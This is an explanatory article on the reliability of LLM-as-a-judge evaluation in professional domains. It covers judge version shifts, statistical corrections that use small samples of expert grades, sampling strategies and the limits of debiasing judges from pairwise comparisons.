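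Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found a worse failure when they had old and new versions of three models score research proposals. The new version of Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, but it still wrote a specific and sensible comment on each, so an evaluator who read a few comments would not have noticed the problem. There was no general trend across the models, as Qwen's new version was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation and Gemma's tended to be stricter. Zhang and Yang recommend scoring a fixed sample with both versions before using the new one, which takes about 200 calls. If all the scores have shifted together, the evaluator can adjust for it. If the order has changed, the evaluator should rescore the old answers, and if nearly all the scores are the same, the evaluator should not use the new version.

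A newer judge is not always better, as GPT-5.1's poor results on the German law exam showed, and neither is a larger one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive sizes of one model family and successive releases of another, and found a robust gain only from the smallest size to the next. When *JHealthBench-L* tested graders against Japanese physicians on 77 cases, Qwen3.8-27B did as well as Claude Opus 5.5 (balanced F1 of 0.85 for both) and better than GPT-6.1 Sol (0.80). Qwen did slightly worse when it reasoned before grading.

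Even the program that extracts a model's chosen option from its answer can change the model's score. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* tested what happens when the program can't identify that option. Guessing the nearest option instead of recording no answer raised one model's accuracy from 44% to 66%. Models that always replied with a clear letter were unaffected, so the problem could go unnoticed until someone tested a model that gave wordier answers.

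### Exam questions and real ones

A proxy that works on exam questions may not work on the questions professionals ask. In *MeditronFO*'s tests, MedGemma-27B, a version of Google's Gemma 3 with extra medical training, beat the ordinary version by 7.3 points on multiple-choice medical questions but scored 0.6 points lower on HealthBench's conversations. A hospital choosing between them by exam results would expect a large benefit that its staff might not see in practice.

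Switching to a different set of written questions can also change how models rank. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52% on HealthBench and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 35%, but on LiveMedBench Claude was slightly ahead, at 17.0% to Gemini's 16.1%. GPT-4.1 is the standard grader for both tests, but their rubrics have different authors, so the questions may not be the only cause. Feng and colleagues avoided the problem by using questions that physicians had actually asked.

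### Signs that call for new expert grades

Evaluators can watch for most of these changes without paying an expert, and then spend the experts' time where something has moved.

| Sign | What experts should grade |
|---|---|
| The leading systems' scores differ by less than the proxy's typical error | Answers from those systems only |
| Experts' own answers score below the systems' | Blind comparisons that include the reference answer |
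| A cited statute, case or guideline has a newer version | The affected references, before any more answers |
| Scores fall on questions written after a system's training | Answers to old and new questions, mixed |
| A stored set of answers gets different scores, or nearly all the same score | Some of those answers, to see which judge is closer |
| Users' questions no longer resemble the test's | Answers to a sample of the users' questions |

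Rescoring a stored set of answers takes the least work of these checks. In Sunkavalli's study, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes, and detecting the smallest took about 100. But stored answers come from old systems and old questions, so rescoring them can detect only changes in the judge. An evaluator who relies on this check alone could get steady scores while the law changes and the systems improve.

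## Correcting a proxy with a small sample of expert grades

Evaluators can use new expert grades to correct a proxy's score, as well as to confirm that the proxy has drifted. Experts grade a random sample, called a calibration sample, of the answers the proxy has graded. The evaluator uses this sample to estimate the proxy's average error, then subtracts that estimate from the proxy's score for the whole test.

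### Subtracting the average error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, described this method for any machine-learning system that cheaply predicts something expensive to measure. Survey statisticians had long used the same calculation, which they call the difference estimator. For a pass rate, it is:

corrected rate = judge's rate on the ungraded answers − (judge's rate on the sample − experts' rate on the sample)

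Suppose a model judge passes 780 of 1,000 answers from one system. On a random sample of 100 other answers from that system, the judge passes 80 and experts pass 70. The judge's pass rate is 10 percentage points too high, so the corrected rate is 78% − 10% = 68%.

The 95% confidence interval is:

corrected rate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the judge's errors / sample size + variance of the judge's verdicts / number of ungraded answers)

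The judge's error is 1 when it wrongly passes an answer, −1 when it wrongly fails one and 0 when it agrees with the experts. The totals of 80 and 70 don't show how often each outcome occurred, so suppose the verdicts on the sample were as follows.

| | Experts pass | Experts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 68 | 12 |
| Judge fails | 2 | 18 |

The variance of the errors is then 0.14 − 0.10² = 0.13, and the variance of the verdicts is 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.17. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.13/100 + 0.17/1,000), or 7.5 points, so the interval runs from 60.5% to 75.5%. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the 100 expert-graded answers. Running the judge on a million more answers would reduce the margin only to 7.1 points.

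The 2.6-point margin on the judge's uncorrected rate of 78% covers only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. It excludes the error from the judge's leniency, so the uncorrected rate looks more precise than the corrected one.

Subtracting the full error is not always the best use of the judge. If the judge's verdicts are mostly noise, the corrected rate can be less precise than the experts' grades alone. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the judge a weight, w:

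weighted rate = experts' rate on the sample + w × (judge's rate on the ungraded answers − judge's rate on the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the simple subtraction, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. The best weight depends on how closely those verdicts follow the experts'. Here it is about 0.68, which gives 70% − 0.68 × 2 = 68.6%, with a margin of 7.0 points.

### Using the judge's sensitivity and specificity

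The other common correction is the formula that Agnoli and colleagues applied to HallOumi's verdicts on Google's AI Overviews. In this formula, sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails.

In the example, sensitivity is 68/70 = 97.1% and specificity is 18/30 = 60%, so the corrected rate is (0.78 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.971 + 0.60 − 1) = 66.5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for model judges, with an interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both error rates.

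| Method | Estimated pass rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 78.0% | 2.6 points, ignoring the judge's errors |
| Experts' 100 grades alone | 70.0% | 9.0 points |
| Subtracting the average error | 68.0% | 7.5 points |
| Weighted subtraction | 68.6% | 7.0 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 66.5% | 12.1 points |

The last method, which uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity, is less precise than ignoring the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that, in large random samples, this method always has a higher variance than simple subtraction unless the judge is perfect. They also compared the methods on people's choices between answers from two AI systems on the website Chatbot Arena, using about 10% of the choices as the calibration sample. The 90% intervals for one system's win rate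 were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with weighted subtraction, 35 to 44 with simple subtraction, and 76 to 96 with sensitivity and specificity.

The judges in that test were poor, and even the best method gained nothing from them. Each calibration sample had only 41 to 49 human choices, which alone would give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide by the standard formula. The test is good evidence about which correction is safest with a poor judge, but it doesn't show that a poor judge is worth using.

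Correcting with sensitivity and specificity works better than subtracting the judge's overall error when the calibration sample has a different mix of good and bad answers from the test. Suppose the evaluator reuses the 100 graded answers for a new system that truly passes 85% of the time. If the judge's error rates stay the same, the judge will pass 0.85 × 97.1% + 0.15 × 40% = 88.6% of the new answers. Subtracting the old error of 10 points gives 78.6%, which is more than 6 points too low because the new system writes fewer bad answers for the judge to pass by mistake. The sensitivity and specificity formula gives the correct 85%.

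### Why a new system needs new expert grades

Reusing old grades in this way saves expert time, but it works only if the judge makes each kind of error equally often on every system's answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with known answers.

On the biology questions, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. Before correction, one judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 13 points below Qwen. Correcting both models' scores with the same sensitivity and specificity increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points that excluded the true difference.

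The reason is that the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are no better than chance. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any mistake in the error rates by about 11.

Weighted subtraction with a separate calibration sample for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but its 15-point lead was too large. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between them, and weakening the conclusion if J is low or the difference is large. A comparison can pass this check and still be wrong. On the mathematics questions, the difference in J was not statistically significant and the two models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded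 zero.

Each system probably needs its own sample of expert grades in law and medicine too. In Zheng and colleagues' study, agreement between model graders and physicians varied considerably depending on which system wrote the answers. A new version of a system, or one that developers have trained on the proxy, counts as a new system for this purpose.

### What a proxy is worth in expert grades

If r is the correlation between the proxy and the expert grades, weighted subtraction with a very large number of ungraded answers reduces the variance of the estimate to (1 − r²) times what the expert grades would give alone. This is equivalent to having 1 / (1 − r²) times as many expert grades. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no unbiased correction based only on pass-or-fail verdicts can do better with a random sample.

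The table applies the formula to correlations from earlier sections. The last column shows how many expert grades an evaluator would need, when also using the proxy, to match the precision of 400 expert grades alone.

| Proxy | r | Value of each expert grade | Grades needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single mark from a language model (Yu and colleagues) | 0.35 | 1.14 | 351 |
| Median model judge in healthcare studies (Li and colleagues) | 0.69 | 1.9 | 210 |
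| DeCE (Yu and colleagues) | 0.78 | 2.6 | 157 |

At 45 minutes per answer, DeCE would reduce the experts' work from 300 hours to about 117, while the single mark would reduce it only to about 263. The actual savings would probably be smaller because, as with choosing the best of many answers, the correlation is likely to be lower within a single system's answers.

Raw agreement is a poor guide to a proxy's value. Suppose experts pass 90% of answers and a judge passes 90% at random. The judge agrees with the experts 82% of the time, and its average error is zero, but its correlation with their grades, r, is also zero, so it saves no expert grades. The evaluator doesn't know in advance that the average error is zero, and estimating it takes as many expert grades as estimating the pass rate directly.

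Dorner and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which a similar correction to older metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, made human grades only about 10% more efficient. In the later studies they cite, which used language models, the gain rarely exceeded 50%.

### The limit of twice the data

The main result of Dorner and colleagues is that a judge no more accurate than the system it grades can at best halve the number of expert grades needed, however many answers it grades. The proof makes four assumptions:

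- The experts and the judge both give pass-or-fail verdicts.
- The judge agrees with the experts on at least half the answers, but on no larger a share than the system gets right.
- The experts grade a random sample.
- The correction is unbiased and uses only the verdicts, ignoring what the questions and answers contain.

Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 answers right and a judge agrees with the experts on 90. The judge then makes as many mistakes as there are bad answers to count. If it misses five of the ten bad answers and wrongly fails five good ones, r² is 0.20 and each expert grade is worth 1.25 expert grades used without the judge. If it catches all ten bad answers but wrongly fails ten good ones, r² is 0.44 and each grade is worth 1.8.

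Dorner and colleagues checked the limit using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, a set of conversations that experts had compared. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the multiplier was often well below two, and it exceeded two only when the leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict raised the multiplier somewhat, but it stayed below two when the judged model was stronger than the judge.

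The limit is higher when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the system. If it makes half as many, the maximum multiplier is four instead of two. This matters for hard professional tests such as Vals AI's legal research test, where the leading system scored about 56% in November 2026. A judge that agreed with lawyers on 90% of answers would make far fewer mistakes than that system. If the judge's mistakes were evenly split between wrong passes and wrong fails, each expert grade would be worth about 2.7 expert grades used alone.

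Rubrics and model solutions also help, because they make judging an answer easier than writing one. The limit is therefore most restrictive when the judge has no such material and the system it grades is usually right. A firm checking a good system's everyday advice is in roughly that position.

### Choosing which answers the experts grade

A simple random sample is the safest choice because each answer has the same chance of selection and the formulas above apply directly. But experts then spend most of their time grading ordinary answers.

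An evaluator can instead divide the answers into groups by risk and draw a random sample from each (stratified sampling). Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers concern drug doses or emergencies. A random sample of 100 from the full set would include about ten of them. If the true pass rate for this high-risk group were 70%, ten grades would give a margin of error of 28 points. Grading 50 answers from each group would reduce it to 13 points.

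To calculate the overall pass rate, the evaluator then has to weight each group's pass rate by its share of all answers, here 0.1 and 0.9. The overall rate's margin of error rises from 9.0 to 11.5 points because experts have graded fewer of the routine answers, which make up most of the test. The evaluator has to decide whether knowing more about the dangerous answers is worth a less precise overall rate.

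Grouping answers by the judge's confidence can make the overall estimate more precise, since a judge may make most of its mistakes in one group. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses this grouping as part of a new correction method. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative tested, and helped most when there were few expert grades.

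It is riskier to send experts only the answers that the judge grades with low stated confidence. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra predict rolls of 500 loaded three-sided dice from written descriptions. Its average stated confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description contained no useful information, and 15 when the description was detailed enough for almost perfect predictions. Stratifying by such an unreliable signal does little harm because experts still grade some answers from every group, but using it to choose all the answers they grade could leave the judge's worst errors unchecked.

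Lail also separates two reasons for uncertainty about a grade. The first is that experts disagree with one another. If half of all physicians think an answer needs a stronger warning, grades from twenty more will only confirm the split. The second is that the judge cannot predict what experts would say, which a few grades can settle. For example, if the judge lacks information about a recent amendment to a statute, one lawyer can correct it.

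The method treats the judge's prediction of how a group of people would split as equivalent to a certain number of human grades. Real grades then update the prediction and reduce the uncertainty that comes from lack of evidence. Lail tested this on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people according to whether the first sentence implied the second. Sending human graders the tenth of pairs with the most uncertainty from lack of evidence removed 83% more error than sending them the tenth with the most total uncertainty.

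A much simpler rule, choosing the pairs with the fewest human labels so far, did almost as well. All the pairs were about equally unfamiliar to the judge, so the method chose mostly by the number of labels. In professional tests, most answers have no expert grade, so counting grades can't distinguish between them. Lail's principle is sensible, but nobody has shown on real professional answers that an evaluator can measure how unfamiliar an answer is to the judge well enough to use it.

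Any targeted selection must also be partly random. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, developed a correction for websites that use earlier results to decide which systems people compare next. The correction weights each human judgment by the inverse of its probability of selection, so a comparison with a 10% chance of being picked counts ten times as much as one that was certain to be picked.

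This fails if some comparisons have no chance of being selected, because the judge's errors on them can't be detected without human choices. Sargent and colleagues proved that random sampling must continue as long as the judge is imperfect, although less is needed with a better judge. In simulations, shifting the remaining choices towards cheaper comparisons cut costs by up to 53% without losing precision.

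### The smallest usable samples

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, introduced a software package that does not correct an LLM judge using fewer than 15 expert grades. Arawjo based this minimum loosely on simulations, in which false positives were hardest to control with about that many grades.

Fifteen expert grades are enough to run the calculation but rarely enough to support a decision. With the judge from the first example, they would leave a margin of error of about 18 points even with unlimited ungraded answers. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 185 expert grades with the judge and about 320 without it. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 grades produce an interval less than 10 points wide, but only because the corrected pass rate is zero and the half of the interval below zero is cut off. With the same judge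 and a corrected rate of 67%, their formula requires about 540 grades for an interval that narrow.

Arawjo suggests using a judge only if its r² is at least 0.4, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. By the formula above, those thresholds correspond to multipliers of 1.67 and 1.25. DeCE's r² of 0.61 is well above the higher threshold, while the single mark's 0.12 is below the lower one.

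With very few expert grades, estimates of the judge's error rates can take implausible values by chance. To limit this, Shen and colleagues use the expert grades to set a plausible range for each error rate. They then choose the pass rate and error rates that best fit all the data, keeping the error rates within those ranges. This adds a small bias but reduces random variation. Without stratification, it reduced the mean squared error by at most about 9%, so it can't replace collecting more grades.

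The correction is needed even when the judge agrees well with experts. In Arawjo's simulations with numerical scores, uncorrected judge scores produced the most false findings when agreement was "almost perfect" by the usual standards. This is probably because a very consistent judge has little random error, so even a small bias towards one system looks statistically significant. In a demonstration with a real judge that had "substantial agreement" with people, the uncorrected scores showed a highly significant difference where none existed.

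### Comparisons alone cannot separate bias from quality

Some evaluators try to avoid expert grades by estimating a judge's bias from its own choices between pairs of answers. They fit a statistical model in which each answer has a quality and the judge adds a bonus for a feature such as length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, July 2026) proved that the judge's choices cannot separate quality from the bonus.

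Suppose a judge's choices imply that a long answer is one point better than a short one. The long answer may be one point better, or it may be one point worse and the judge added two points for its length. If the bonus applies to all long answers and their assumed quality is lowered to match, both explanations predict the same result in every comparison, so more comparisons don't help to tell them apart. In 48 sets of choices by real judges, changing the assumed length bonus made no difference to how well the model fitted, even when Xu and colleagues used 26 times as many comparisons.

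Standard software still produces a "debiased" score because it is built on the assumption that quality is unrelated to length. When this is roughly true, the correction helps. On five cheaper judges that strongly favoured elaborate answers, it added 20 to 32 percentage points to the share of the five best answers that the ranking found. But it did harm once the correlation between quality and length passed a threshold of 0.22 to 0.60, depending on the test. Longer professional answers are often more complete, so the assumption is risky in law and medicine.

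A bias towards the answer shown first is different, because the evaluator can show the same pair in both orders. Xu and colleagues similarly propose testing for length bias by giving the judge a short and a long version of the same content, so that any preference has to come from the length. An evaluator can also use a few trusted grades to check whether the correction improves the ranking. With at least ten such grades, the check never approved a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, although the researchers say the true error rate could be as high as 6%.

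### What the correction leaves unchanged

As with HallOumi, correcting the average does not show which verdicts are wrong. In the first example, experts failed 12 of the 80 sampled answers that the judge had passed, so about 117 of the 780 answers it passed in the main test are probably bad. A lawyer who wants to rely on a particular answer still has to check it.

The sample also has to represent the answers it was drawn from, and it can stop doing so if graders skip some of them. Yang and colleagues let lawyers skip tasks outside their expertise, which is reasonable because a guess by the wrong specialist is of little use. But if an evaluator allows this in a calibration sample, the graded answers will include too few specialised questions, and the judge may be worst at those. The evaluator should find another specialist for each skipped answer instead of replacing it with an easier one.

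Finally, the correction moves the proxy's score towards the experts' verdicts, right or wrong. If the experts differed as much as Hufeld's most generous and strictest markers, the corrected rate would depend heavily on who did the grading. The confidence interval doesn't include this uncertainty because the formula treats the expert's verdict as the truth. Having three experts grade each answer would reduce the problem, but 100 grades would then cover only 33 answers. In the first example, that would widen the margin from about 7 points to 12.
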